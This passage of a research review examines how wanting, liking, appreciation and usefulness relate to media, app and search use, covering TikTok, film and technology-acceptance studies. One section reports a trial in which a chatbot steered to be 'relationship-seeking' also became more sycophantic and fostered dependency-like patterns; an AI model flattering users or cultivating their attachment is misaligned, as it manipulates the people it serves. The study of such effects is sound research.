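Part of the link between urges and checking is close to circular. A person who often feels an urge to check her phone probably does check it often, and she may judge the strength of her urges partly by remembering how often she gives in. Enjoyment is less close in meaning to checking, so it would have correlated less with checking even without sensitisation.

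The contrast was smaller in a study of 411 people by the same researchers, who preregistered it by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward* (2022), Wadsley and Ihssen reported that liking did predict use this time. Liking explained 6% of the variance in checking, and wanting added another 13%. For problematic use, the figures were 5% and 12%. For time spent on social networks, liking explained 5% and wanting added only 2%.

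In this study, checking was more closely related to urges than to enjoyment, while time spent was related to both about equally. If that holds more widely, how often people open an app may be one of the metrics most affected by wanting an app more than liking it, even though return visits looked like a better sign of satisfaction than minutes.

### Fourteen temptations

*The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"* (File, Bőthe and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of substance, including alcohol and nicotine, with ten behaviours, including gambling, social media use, watching TV series and working. It surveyed 749 people in Hungary, 679 of whom said they had overdone at least one of these in the past year.

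Participants imagined a tempting situation, such as sitting in front of their favourite drink. They rated how good they would feel before, during and after, and how much willpower they would need to resist or stop. File and colleagues used the willpower rating to measure wanting because asking people directly what they want can mislead. A recovering alcoholic may sincerely say that he doesn't want a drink at a party but still need a lot of willpower to refuse one.

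People who used a substance or did an activity more intensively said they would need more willpower. The standardised coefficients (the predicted change in standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity) were 0.23 before, 0.18 during and 0.48 after. For liking, they were −0.09 before and −0.07 during, with no detectable relation after. So heavier users wanted these things more and liked them very slightly less, as the theory predicts. The pattern for wanting was similar for substances and behaviours.

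The figure of 0.48 is probably inflated. For the period afterwards, respondents said how hard it would be to abstain for the next 24 hours, which is a bigger sacrifice for someone who smokes every day than for someone who smokes once a week. Willpower also depends on whether a person has a reason to resist. A keen amateur pianist might need a lot of willpower to stay away from the piano for a day, but the survey would have missed him unless he thought he played too much. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's wanting grew.

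### What people can't report

A deeper problem with questionnaires is that the process Robinson and Berridge discovered in rats isn't quite what people mean by wanting. They call it *incentive salience*, the motivational pull that dopamine gives to rewards and to anything that predicts them. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish this process from conscious, reasoned desire. The two normally work together, but a person can sincerely want to give up smoking while the sight of a cigarette still triggers an urge to smoke.

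People sometimes want something without noticing that they do. Robinson and Berridge describe a study by Fischman in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said that both buttons delivered nothing and often insisted that they had pressed them equally.

Berridge describes a similar effect in ordinary adults who were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Thirsty people shown happy faces then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and those shown angry faces drank less. The faces did not change participants' reported mood, so a questionnaire given just before the drink would not have shown the difference.

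In a 2022 study, Wadsley and Ihssen tried to measure wanting without asking people about it. Participants pressed keys to move towards or away from the logos of social networks and other phone apps. They took an average of 666 milliseconds to approach a social network's logo and 784 to approach another app's. Those with a stronger tendency to approach the social networks' logos checked social networks slightly more often, but their use was not more problematic. Almost everyone may feel some automatic pull towards these logos, in which case the pull can't explain why only some people have trouble stopping.

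### Working for TikTok

Animal researchers often measure wanting by how hard an animal will work for a reward. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues adapted this method in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (2026) to test whether TikTok has the effects that incentive-sensitisation theory would predict.

In the first experiment, 95 adults aged 18 to 27 came to a laboratory twice, about a week apart. They could earn points by completing mouse-clicking challenges. The easiest required 30% of a person's top clicking speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest 90% for 17 seconds. Completing a challenge earned between two and five points. Anyone who turned one down got one point and waited for as long as the challenge would have taken. The researchers told participants that the more points they earned, the more of a 10-minute break they could spend on TikTok in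 one session, or Netflix in the other, instead of reading magazines. In reality, everyone got the same amount of time on the app. During the break, participants rated how pleasant the app was.

A person might accept a challenge because the reward was large or the effort small, so Gunschera and colleagues used a model to separate these reasons from a general willingness to work:

Probability of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + V)), where V = (reward sensitivity × reward) − (effort sensitivity × effort²)

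V is the value of the offer to that person, and α is her general tendency to accept, which the researchers used to measure wanting. If the reward exactly balances the effort, V is 0, so a person with an α of 0 accepts half the time and one with an α of 1 accepts 73% of the time.

The gap between wanting and liking was 0.37 standard deviations larger for TikTok than for Netflix. The data were about 145 times as likely if such a difference existed as if it did not. The gap was larger because people enjoyed TikTok less; they were about equally willing to work for the two apps (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.28).

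The second experiment, carried out online, compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. The gap was about the same in both groups. The people who felt addicted liked TikTok more than the others did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they craved something they no longer enjoyed. The gap was not related to scores on a widely used questionnaire about social media addiction in either experiment.

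These results are evidence against incentive sensitisation on TikTok, though less decisive than Gunschera and colleagues suggest. The second experiment provided weak evidence that its two groups wanted TikTok equally, since the data were only about 1.5 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. A comparison with Netflix would also miss any sensitisation that both apps cause.

The task may not have been very sensitive to how much people wanted TikTok. In one half of the second experiment, participants worked for a version of TikTok with no colour or sound. They found this version much less pleasant, by nearly a standard deviation, but their general willingness to work for it did not change. They may have wanted TikTok just as much without colour or sound, but it seems at least as likely that α mostly reflected how willing they were to click for points. The theory is also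 about bursts of wanting in response to cues, such as a notification that appears while someone is trying to work, and deciding whether to click for 14 seconds is a very different situation.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

The studies of social media compared people or apps, so they couldn't show whether wanting and liking diverged over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for such a divergence in two randomised trials with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 used it in a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

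Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's manner with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it produces text. Adding the vector made the chatbot "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot colder and more formal. The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions, from −1 (the coldest) to +1 (the warmest). They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

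After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. The first two ratings measured liking. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. People did not find the warm versions any more helpful, and this did not change over the month.

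The researchers measured wanting mainly with one statement, which participants rated every Friday: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher on average for the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warm ones. But people felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it as the weeks went by, especially if they had a warm version.

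Wanting and liking therefore diverged only slightly. Over 20 sessions, the warm versions' ratings for engagingness fell by only about 3 points, and they were still higher than the cold versions' at the end. The difference in slopes implies that sadness rose by roughly 3 points more with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Most of the overall rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People can be sad that something is ending without having wanted it more all along, and these participants were also losing some paid work.

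Sadness at parting is an odd measure of incentive salience, because it is a conscious feeling about losing something, whereas incentive salience is a pull towards getting it. If the sadness does grow with use, it looks at least as much like the unpleasant reaction in opponent-process theory as like incentive salience.

Other measures come closer to wanting. After using the warm versions for a month, people rated themselves about 6 points out of 100 more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. At the end of the study, participants could also spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, though the researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random. Averaged across versions, people were not detectably more likely to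 say goodbye to warm chatbots than to cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their wanting and liking had gone up or down. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%, while liking rose and wanting fell for 14%. The remaining 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, there was one more for every 11. But the method counts any rise or fall, however small, so the 23% would include a person whose sadness went up slightly in the last week while her ratings drifted down.

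Liking, sadness and interest in future companionship peaked at moderate warmth, around +0.5. The typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3 on the same scale. The warm versions also moved people's view of the chatbot 14 points away from tool and towards friend, and made them slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. These effects may not come from warmth alone, because in separate tests the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic.

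After a month, the warm chatbots had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression or general well-being, so any value people got from them besides enjoyment did not show up in their health. The warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this benefit faded over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. This may be because talking about politics helped, since the emotional group did no worse than people who had used the chatbot only once.

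### If it isn't addiction

People can work as hard for one app as for another while enjoying it less. Gunschera and colleagues' participants were willing to work about equally hard for TikTok and Netflix, but their own ratings showed that they enjoyed one less than the other. A service that measured only their effort would have missed this difference. That is a problem for revealed preference even if dopamine plays no part in it.

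There are plenty of more ordinary explanations. People may open an app out of habit, or because it is the easiest thing to do while waiting for a bus. They may remember one brilliant clip from last night and forget twenty dull ones, which would make remembered utility a poor guide to experienced utility. Or they may use the app for reasons that have little to do with pleasure, such as keeping up with a friend's bad news.

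The best way to close the gap depends on its cause. If people misjudge how much they will enjoy a session, it might help to show them how they rated previous ones. If they are bored, they need something better to do. Sensitisation would be harder to deal with, because neither correcting a person's expectations nor a few weeks away from the app would remove the urge to use it. A good test for sensitisation would be to follow heavy users for several months after they quit, and see whether the logo still makes them want to open the app when they no longer expect to enjoy using it.

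## What do people value in media besides enjoyment?

People often choose films they expect to upset them. Oliver and Bartsch (2010), in *Appreciation as Audience Response*, point out that the two most commercially successful films up to that time, *Gone with the Wind* and *Titanic*, are not cheerful stories.

This is hard to reconcile with *mood management theory*, which the media researcher Dolf Zillmann developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people use media to get out of bad moods and to become less bored or stressed. There is good evidence for it, such as the finding that people in a bad mood prefer comedies. But sad people sometimes choose sad songs and films, which ought to make them feel worse.

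Some researchers have looked for a hidden benefit in sad films. A sad viewer might feel better after watching someone worse off, or learn something about coping. She might even be glad to feel sad, because she thinks it is right to feel for people who suffer. Other researchers have concluded that pleasure is only one of the things people look for in a film.

### Pleasure and meaning

Oliver and Raney (2011), in *Entertainment as Pleasurable and Meaningful*, distinguish between *hedonic* motives, the desire for pleasure, and *eudaimonic* motives, the desire for meaning or insight into human life. (*Eudaimonia* is Aristotle's word for a fulfilled life, but media researchers use it more narrowly.) They developed measures of both in four studies. Raney, Oliver and Bartsch, in *Eudaimonia as Media Effect*, report that people with stronger eudaimonic motives tended to be more reflective and to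 search for meaning in their own lives, while those with stronger hedonic motives tended to be more optimistic and playful.

A person's motive for choosing something need not match their response to it. Someone might pick a war film for the battle scenes and end up crying over a minor character. Oliver and Bartsch call the pleasurable response *enjoyment*, which is close to what psychologists mean by liking. They define the other response, *appreciation*, as seeing deeper meaning in something, feeling moved by it and wanting to think further about it. Both would count as satisfaction, so a service that asks only "Did you enjoy this?" could miss appreciation.

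### Measuring appreciation

Oliver and Bartsch first asked 141 people to complete sentences such as "I really like a movie when the movie makes me ___." They used the answers to write 80 statements about fun, suspense, artistic value, meaning and lasting impressions. Then 268 American students rated the statements for the last film they had seen.

Factor analysis produced four of the five expected groups. Artistic value did not form its own group, because some of its statements were grouped with those about meaning and the rest were scattered. Most of the negative statements formed a single group regardless of subject, so students could apparently distinguish between reasons for liking a film but not between reasons for disliking one.

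The final scale has three statements for each group. One of the statements about fun is "I had a good time watching this movie." The three statements in the group Oliver and Bartsch call moving and thought-provoking are "I found this movie to be very meaningful", "I was moved by this movie" and "The movie was thought provoking." These three had loadings of 0.72 to 0.87 on their own factor and close to zero on the fun factor.

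The students distinguished less clearly between the words "enjoy" and "appreciate". Their ratings of "I enjoyed this movie" and "I appreciated this movie" correlated at 0.51. In a later study, film students rated *The Graduate*, *Blade Runner* and *Dr. Strangelove* straight after watching them in a cinema, and the correlation was above 0.65 for each film.

### Films people appreciate more than they enjoy

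For another study, Oliver and Bartsch randomly assigned 285 students to different lists of films. The serious list included *Schindler's List* and *Hotel Rwanda*, the light one *American Pie* and *Wedding Crashers*, and the action list *Casino Royale* and *Saw*. Each student chose the film she liked best from her list and rated it from 1 to 7. (A fourth group rated the last film they had seen.)

| Average rating | Serious films | Light films | Action films |
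|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation | 6.53 | 4.64 | 4.70 |
| Enjoyment | 5.80 | 6.45 | 5.87 |
| Moving and thought-provoking | 6.19 | 3.22 | 3.35 |
| Fun | 5.62 | 6.35 | 5.71 |

Students appreciated the serious films far more than the light ones and enjoyed them somewhat less. The difference in appreciation is partly a result of how Oliver and Bartsch chose the films, because they used an earlier group's ratings of enjoyment and appreciation. The high enjoyment ratings are also unsurprising, since students didn't have to rate films they disliked.

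A better test is to compare enjoyment and appreciation among people who rated the same type of film. In that comparison, students who found a film more moving appreciated it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.58) but did not enjoy it detectably more (0.03). Fun predicted enjoyment strongly (0.65) and appreciation only weakly (0.12). Across all the films, suspense had no relation to enjoyment but correlated at 0.35 with appreciation, although researchers usually think of thrills as a form of enjoyment.

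### Different needs, or different speeds?

One theory is that enjoyment is immediate pleasure, while appreciation comes from meeting deeper psychological needs, such as competence (feeling capable), autonomy (feeling free to choose) and relatedness (feeling close to others). But Tamborini, Grizzard and colleagues (2011), in *Media enjoyment as need satisfaction*, found that competence and autonomy helped explain how much people enjoyed video games, beyond the games' effects on mood and arousal. Either these needs contribute to both enjoyment and appreciation, or "enjoyment" in that study included some of what Oliver and Bartsch would call appreciation. Oliver, Bowman and colleagues, in *Video games as meaningful entertainment experiences*, randomly assigned 512 people to recall either a particularly fun game or a particularly meaningful one. Enjoyment was high in both groups, so a game can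 be meaningful without being less enjoyable.

Lewis, Tamborini and Weber (2014), in *Testing a Dual-Process Model of Media Enjoyment and Appreciation*, instead explain the difference by how people judge a story. If the hero rescues her friend and the villain goes to prison, viewers approve automatically, and this quick judgement produces enjoyment. If the hero can save a stranger only by betraying her brother, viewers have to weigh loyalty against compassion, and this slower process produces appreciation. Raney and colleagues report that people took longer to process stories with a moral conflict and appreciated them more. But the theory seems incomplete, because people also say they feel moved by simple acts of kindness, which present no dilemma.

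### After the credits

If appreciation differs from enjoyment, it might also have different effects. Psychologists who study recovery from stress distinguish between relaxation, detachment (no longer thinking about the problem), mastery (feeling competent) and control over one's time. *Intellectual Television Harms Relaxation, Games Help Us Detach?* (Grady, Ellithorpe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2014 study by Rieger and others linked hedonic media to relaxation and detachment, and eudaimonic media to mastery. *Media-Induced Recovery* (Rieger, Reinecke and Bente, 2017) then compared positive with negative film clips. A later article, *Watching down cortisol levels*, cites the results as evidence that unpleasant clips can help people recover too.

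Some evidence also comes from what people do. Raney and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartsch and Schneider in which people who had watched a moving film scene about a political issue spent more time reading news articles about that issue. In another experiment, people who had watched an uplifting television clip spent longer helping a researcher.

The evidence from ordinary viewing is weaker. Wirz, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful*, tracked 28 students' use of Netflix for ten days and questioned them after each of 78 sessions. The more students had enjoyed a session, the happier they said their day was, but how meaningful they found it had no detectable relation to any of the three kinds of well-being measured. With 28 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In the same researchers' survey of 536 people, those who had found a programme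 more meaningful reported better days. But they were recalling the last time they had watched television for entertainment, and a good day may have made the programme seem more meaningful.

### Is appreciation just a more respectable enjoyment?

A sceptic could argue that appreciation ratings mostly reflect a film's reputation, because people say "I appreciated it" when "I enjoyed it" would sound wrong. Few people would want to tell a researcher that *Schindler's List* was fun, or that it didn't move them.

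The correlations partly support the sceptic. Enjoyment and appreciation shared about a quarter of their variance in Oliver and Bartsch's first study and more than 40% in the cinema study. The correlation fell to 0.23 only in the study with the film lists, where students read in the questionnaire that people sometimes appreciate a film without enjoying it. Oliver and Bartsch attribute the low correlation to this instruction, which they admit was somewhat suggestive. But the lists must also have lowered the correlation, because they included films that an earlier group had appreciated and others that it had merely enjoyed. The published averages and standard errors imply a correlation of about 0.35 among students who rated the same type of film. The two ratings could still be measuring different things, but they are less distinct than a correlation of 0.23 implies.

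Reputation can't easily explain why people took longer to process stories with a moral conflict, or why they read more news after a moving scene. Not everyone gives the respectable answer, either. Raney and colleagues cite a study in which people with more manipulative or callous personalities were more likely to call moving clips corny and silly. Men report eudaimonic motives at least as strong as women's but say that films move them less, perhaps because they don't like to admit to crying. So self-reports of appreciation are biased, but probably not always upwards.

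Wirz and colleagues argue that people also value *psychological richness* (novelty, variety and interest), and that appreciation may combine this with eudaimonic experience. Someone might watch a documentary about deep-sea fish out of curiosity, without finding it especially funny or moving. In the researchers' survey, richness correlated at 0.69 with eudaimonic experience, while eudaimonic and hedonic experience correlated at only 0.42. The overlap with richness was almost the same when they used Oliver and Bartsch's statements, one of which is about whether a film was thought-provoking.

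Wirz and colleagues attribute the overlap to the questionnaires, and their own could be clearer. One of its three statements about richness, which begins "I enjoy that I have learned something new", combines enjoyment with learning. Until someone writes clearer statements, it will be hard to tell whether richness is a third response or part of appreciation.

### Can a short video be meaningful?

A video doesn't have to be long to move people. Raney and colleagues mention that slow-motion footage of coloured drops falling into milk has inspired awe. They prefer the term "eudaimonic experiences" to "eudaimonic content" because a scene that moves one viewer may seem sentimental to another.

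*Human-made vs. AI-generated* (2026) used a 12-second Instagram video of a performer making fast geometric hand movements to a beat as its example of hedonic content. Most people probably find it merely fun to watch, but a dancer who knows how many years such control takes might be moved by it. If appreciation is slow, a feed may also leave too little time for it, because the next clip starts before the viewer has thought about the last one.

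Grady and colleagues' study shows how little researchers know about what people see in their feeds. They asked 407 American students and other adults what media they had used in the hour before sleep. Of the 555 occasions they could classify, 388 involved social media, 143 television or films, and 24 games. They could rate how challenging the content was for only 192 occasions, because they couldn't tell from an answer such as "TikTok" what the person had seen.

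When people could rate the content, they found intellectually demanding material 0.84 points less relaxing on a scale from 0 to 10. Emotionally demanding material had no detectable effect on relaxation, so a sad film at bedtime may be as restful as a cheerful one. People who felt guilty about their viewing were less relaxed, less detached from their problems and less in control of their time. The study was a survey, so people who were already tense may have felt guiltier about their viewing.

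### The same fifty minutes

A log of viewing time doesn't record whether people enjoyed or appreciated what they watched. If the viewer with the dripping tap spent 50 minutes on comedy sketches one night and 50 minutes on a documentary about a hospice the next, the two entries would look the same. Lewis, Grizzard and colleagues found in *Are Enjoyment and Appreciation Both Yardsticks of Popularity?* that films with larger audiences tended to score higher on both enjoyment and appreciation, after accounting for their budgets. A large audience is therefore some evidence that people liked a film, but it doesn't distinguish enjoyment from appreciation either.

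Adding up viewing time over a year can also be misleading. Suppose a man watches a three-hour film about a famine once, thinks about it for weeks and never wants to see it again. He also watches a 90-minute comedy three times. The comedy gets 270 minutes and the famine film 180, although he might say the famine film mattered more. A film that moves him can even shorten a session, if he turns off the television to think.

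Viewing time becomes more informative once someone has classified the content. Raney and colleagues describe a study of short online videos in which more empathetic people watched more of the meaningful ones, but not more of the funny or informative ones. The researchers could see this only because they knew which type each video was. A streaming service could label its films this way, but the labels would describe a typical viewer's response. When Oliver and Bartsch had students rate the same three films, the students differed in how moving they found each one.

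Asking people whether they appreciated something would fill part of this gap, but it would not establish considered approval. Appreciation is a response to a film or video, while considered approval is a person's judgment of how they used the system, made knowing the relevant facts. The viewer could be deeply moved by the hospice documentary at one in the morning and still wish she had saved it for the weekend. She could also be moved by a video of a stranger's generosity, then learn that an advertising agency had staged it. After a bad day at work, she might watch half an hour of silly sketches, find nothing in them to appreciate, and still be happy with that choice a week later.

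## Do people use a system because it is useful or because it is pleasant?

People spend hours a day using software they find neither enjoyable nor meaningful, because it gets their work done. In the 1980s, researchers studying information systems in companies wanted to know why employees used some programs and not others. Their most influential answer was the *technology acceptance model*, which explains use by people's beliefs about a system.

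In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) developed questionnaires for the model's two central beliefs. *Perceived usefulness* is how far a person believes that a system would improve her performance at work. A typical statement is "Using the information system improves my job performance." *Perceived ease of use* is how far she believes that using it would be free of effort. A typical statement might be that the program is easy to learn. According to the model, these beliefs affect her intention to use the system, which leads to use.

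Davis found that usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program and, in a separate group, at 0.85 with how much people expected to use one in future. For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. He suggested that ease of use may lead people to use a program mainly by making it more useful, presumably because people who spend less time struggling with a program get more done.

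In another 1989 study, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw followed 107 users of a word processor. After 14 weeks, usefulness explained more than half the variance in their intentions to use it. Ease of use had a small effect that faded over time, as one might expect once people have learned how to use the program.

The original model also included a person's attitude to using the system, roughly how much she liked the idea, but Davis and his colleagues later dropped it. Wang and Scheepers (2012) explain in *Understanding the Intrinsic Motivations of User Acceptance of Hedonic Information Systems* that people may use a program that helps them at work even if they dislike it. If so, an office worker's daily use of a program is weak evidence that she enjoys it.

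### Adding enjoyment

Psychologists call motivation *extrinsic* when people do something for a separate result, and *intrinsic* when they do it for its own sake. *Effects of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivators* (Wu and Lu, 2013) gives reading a textbook for an exam as an example of extrinsic motivation and solving a puzzle as an example of intrinsic motivation. Perceived usefulness is an extrinsic reason to use a system, so the original model did not account for people who use one because they enjoy making charts.

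In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivation to Use Computers in the Workplace*, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1992) added *perceived enjoyment* to usefulness as a predictor of people's intentions to use a system. Perceived enjoyment is how fun the system is to use, apart from any effect on performance. In their first study, on word processing, the standardised coefficients were 0.68 for usefulness and only 0.16 for enjoyment. In their second, on business graphics programs, they were 0.79 and 0.15. Together, the two beliefs explained 62% of the variance in intentions in the first study and 75% in the second.

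They also found a positive *interaction* between the two beliefs. Enjoyment made more difference to people's intentions when they thought the program was useful, and usefulness made more difference when they enjoyed it. Making a useless office program more fun would therefore achieve little.

The small coefficients for enjoyment hide how closely it went with intentions. If the figures for the first study all come from one regression, usefulness and enjoyment must have correlated at about 0.6:

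(0.62 − 0.68² − 0.16²) ÷ (2 × 0.68 × 0.16) ≈ 0.61

Enjoyment would then have correlated with intentions at about 0.57, mostly because the people who enjoyed the word processor also found it useful. The regression can't show whether people enjoyed the program because it helped them, or thought it helped them because they enjoyed it. Van der Heijden (2002), in *On the Cognitive-Affective Structure of Attitudes Toward Information Systems*, notes that studies of this kind often find a large overlap and people tend to bring their feelings into line with their beliefs over time. Agarwal and Karahanna suggest the reverse, that absorbed users infer that a program must be useful.

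The model also explained intentions better than it explained use. In the first study, intentions correlated with use at 0.63, and the two beliefs affected use only through intentions, so they explained about 25% of the variance in use (0.62 × 0.63²). Most of the variance came from other factors, including errors in measuring use.

### Systems meant for pleasure

Word processors and graphics programs are tools for work, so it isn't surprising that usefulness mattered more. Van der Heijden instead chose a system that people might use for fun, a Dutch film website. It had practical features, such as cinema listings, and features just for amusement, such as gossip about film stars and logos for mobile phones. He expected beliefs about usefulness to drive use of the practical features, and feelings to drive use of the others. In May 2002, he invited 5,500 of the site's 14,920 registered users,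 chosen at random, to take a survey.

Van der Heijden's 2004 model of why people use pleasure-oriented systems was also based on a film website. Enjoyment and ease of use predicted people's intentions to use the site better than usefulness did. In *Taking "Fun and Games" Seriously*, Lowry, Gaskin and colleagues (2013) report that the coefficient for usefulness was 0.15, which they consider too small to matter in practice. Enjoyment had the same coefficient in the 1992 study of business graphics, where usefulness was the stronger predictor.

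Lowry and colleagues object that the film website was partly a practical tool. One of van der Heijden's statements about usefulness was "I can better decide which movie I want to go see", which describes a benefit that has little to do with enjoying the site. Usefulness might matter even less in a system used more purely for pleasure. Wang and Scheepers cite two studies in which usefulness had no significant effect on people's intention to play online games, and they leave it out of their own model. This simplifies the model but means it can't detect any effect usefulness does have.

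Lowry and colleagues instead keep usefulness and redefine it for games as being useful for things like relaxing or having fun. This makes it hard to distinguish from enjoyment, and a strong correlation between the two could be another case of the jangle fallacy. But the redefinition makes sense if usefulness is how well a system gave a person what he came for. A comedy app that makes a tired man laugh is then useful to him because it is pleasant. The two reasons for using a system are easy to separate only when the person's goal lies outside the activity, as when he fills in a tax return.

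### What 303 studies found

Wu and Lu combined 303 studies from 1989 to 2009 and sorted them by whether people used the system mainly for work or study, mainly for pleasure, or for both. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for measurement error.

| Main purpose of the system | Usefulness and intention | Enjoyment and intention | Usefulness and use | Enjoyment and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
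| Work or study | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Pleasure | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

For work systems, usefulness clearly matters more than enjoyment. Wu and Lu conclude that the reverse is true for pleasure systems, but their evidence is thinner. Enjoyment predicted intentions to use these systems better than usefulness did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The difference was larger for predicting use, but it came from only 15 studies of usefulness and 8 of enjoyment, and was significant only by a lenient standard. Their results do support the claim that enjoyment matters more in pleasure systems than in work systems.

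The category of pleasure systems may be too broad to show more than this, because it includes online shops and news sites as well as games. In two of the studies of online games, enjoyment correlated with intention at 0.83 and 0.79, and usefulness at only 0.41 and 0.55. People may enjoy browsing an online shop, but they also use it to buy things they need. In Koufaris's study of an online shop, the two correlations were almost equal (0.64 for enjoyment and 0.65 for usefulness), and in Ha and Stoel's, the correlation was higher for usefulness (0.68) than for enjoyment (0.52).

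In 2012, Venkatesh, Thong and Xu adapted one of the model's successors to consumers by adding *hedonic motivation* (much the same as perceived enjoyment), value for money and habit. In their survey of 1,512 mobile internet users in Hong Kong, the new version explained 74% of the variance in intentions and 52% of the variance in use, compared with 56% and 40% for the old one. Habit can explain use that has little to do with either usefulness or pleasure.

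All these studies compared people who already differed in how useful and enjoyable they found a system. An experiment can change one of these qualities and test whether the other changes too. In Kirk and colleagues' chatbot trial, people found the warmer versions more engaging but no more helpful, so a system can become more pleasant without seeming more useful. The trial can't show whether people would have chosen to use the warmer versions more, because participants in the main trial had agreed to a fixed schedule.

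### Can the questionnaires be trusted?

Perceived usefulness is a belief, and people can be wrong about how much a program helps them. A manager may be sure that her elaborate spreadsheet saves time when a page of notes would be quicker. Her belief can still explain why she uses the spreadsheet, so a model based on perceived usefulness can predict use well even if the system gives its users little help.

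Some of the correlations are also higher than they should be. Across all of Wu and Lu's studies, usefulness correlated at 0.61 with intention but at only 0.42 with use. This is partly because plans change, and partly because people usually report their beliefs and intentions in the same questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske warned that using the same method for two measures can raise the correlation between them. The statements about usefulness and intention can also be close in meaning. It would sound odd to agree that a system is useful in your job and then say you don't intend to use it.

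Figures for use often come from people's own reports, as they did in Davis's first study. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* tested the model on an e-mail system and presented actual recorded use as a new kind of measure. The correlation between usefulness and use ranged from −0.35 to 0.98 in individual studies, so the average of 0.42 is a poor guide to any particular system.

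The model works best when people can choose whether to use a system, unlike the employee who can only get her money back through her company's expenses system. Researchers have rarely studied this kind of pressure, and only one of the 303 studies measured whether people used a system to avoid punishment. Wu and Lu also found that use correlated at 0.46 with how relevant a system was to a person's job, slightly higher than the figure for usefulness, though this result comes from only six studies. People may use some systems a lot simply because their job keeps requiring it.

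### The same log for different reasons

Suppose a nurse and a student each open the same messaging app 20 times a day. The nurse's ward uses it to arrange shifts, and the student uses it to joke with friends. Their logs might look alike. But if the ward moves to another app, the nurse will probably stop using this one immediately, even if she preferred it. The student will stay until his friends leave or he gets bored. A company that knew only the number of visits could not predict when either of them would leave.

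Knowing what kind of system produced a log helps us guess why people used the system. A good first guess is that people play a game because they enjoy it and use payroll software because it is useful or required. The kind of system also affects what usage figures its designers hope for. *An acceptance model for useful and fun information systems* (Chesney, 2006) describes prolonged use, rather than productive use, as the goal of a purely recreational system. Extra minutes may therefore be a sign that the design is working in a game, but that users are having trouble finding the right form in payroll software.

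The distinction between useful and pleasant systems helps less when people use a system for both. Chesney points out that useful and recreational systems are not at opposite ends of one scale. *Dual Information Systems*, a review of research on dual-purpose systems, gives the examples of Twitter, which people also use for news and political campaigns, and Facebook, where they also buy and sell goods. *Is it a tool or a toy?* (2019) adds that people can see the same system's purpose as anything from pure utility to pure play. For these systems, an analyst may learn more from the person using them than from the product itself.

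Van der Heijden's idea of looking at separate features could help. On the film website, a visit to the cinema listings suggests a practical purpose, and a visit to the gossip page suggests fun. Similarly, a video app could separate the videos people search for from those that autoplay starts. Usefulness would then probably account for four minutes of viewing by the woman with the dripping tap, but not the other 46. But the apprentice plumber's log would look the same as hers if he let autoplay run for 46 minutes because each new tutorial taught him something.

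## Can a search succeed and leave the searcher dissatisfied, or fail and leave them satisfied?

Search is well suited to studying mistaken beliefs about a system's usefulness, because many searches have a right answer. *Search success* means that the searcher found that answer, and *searcher satisfaction* is the searcher's own rating of the search. Before web search engines existed, researchers were already asking whether one implies the other. Ankeny (1991), in *Evaluating End-User Services*, compared satisfaction with success among 600 untrained users of online search services.

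Suppose the viewer with the dripping tap searches for the size of washer she needs. Her search could end in four ways.

| | She is satisfied | She is dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| She finds the right size | The first page she opens gives it | She finds it after half an hour of pop-ups and old forum threads |
| She doesn't | A clear, well-illustrated page gives her the wrong size | Every page contradicts the last, and she gives up |

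If she orders the wrong size, she may not find out until it arrives. By then she has already given the search five stars.

### Results compared with effort

A successful search can leave people dissatisfied if they weigh what they found against the effort it took. In *Understanding and Predicting Graded Search Satisfaction*, Jiang, Awadallah and colleagues (2015) tested this idea on 476 sessions from Bing's logs, each with at least two queries. Three paid annotators retraced each session and opened the pages the searcher had clicked on. They rated the results of each query from 0 (not useful) to 2 (very useful), and satisfaction with the whole session from 1 to 5. Jiang and colleagues measured the outcome by the sum of the query ratings and effort by the number of queries.

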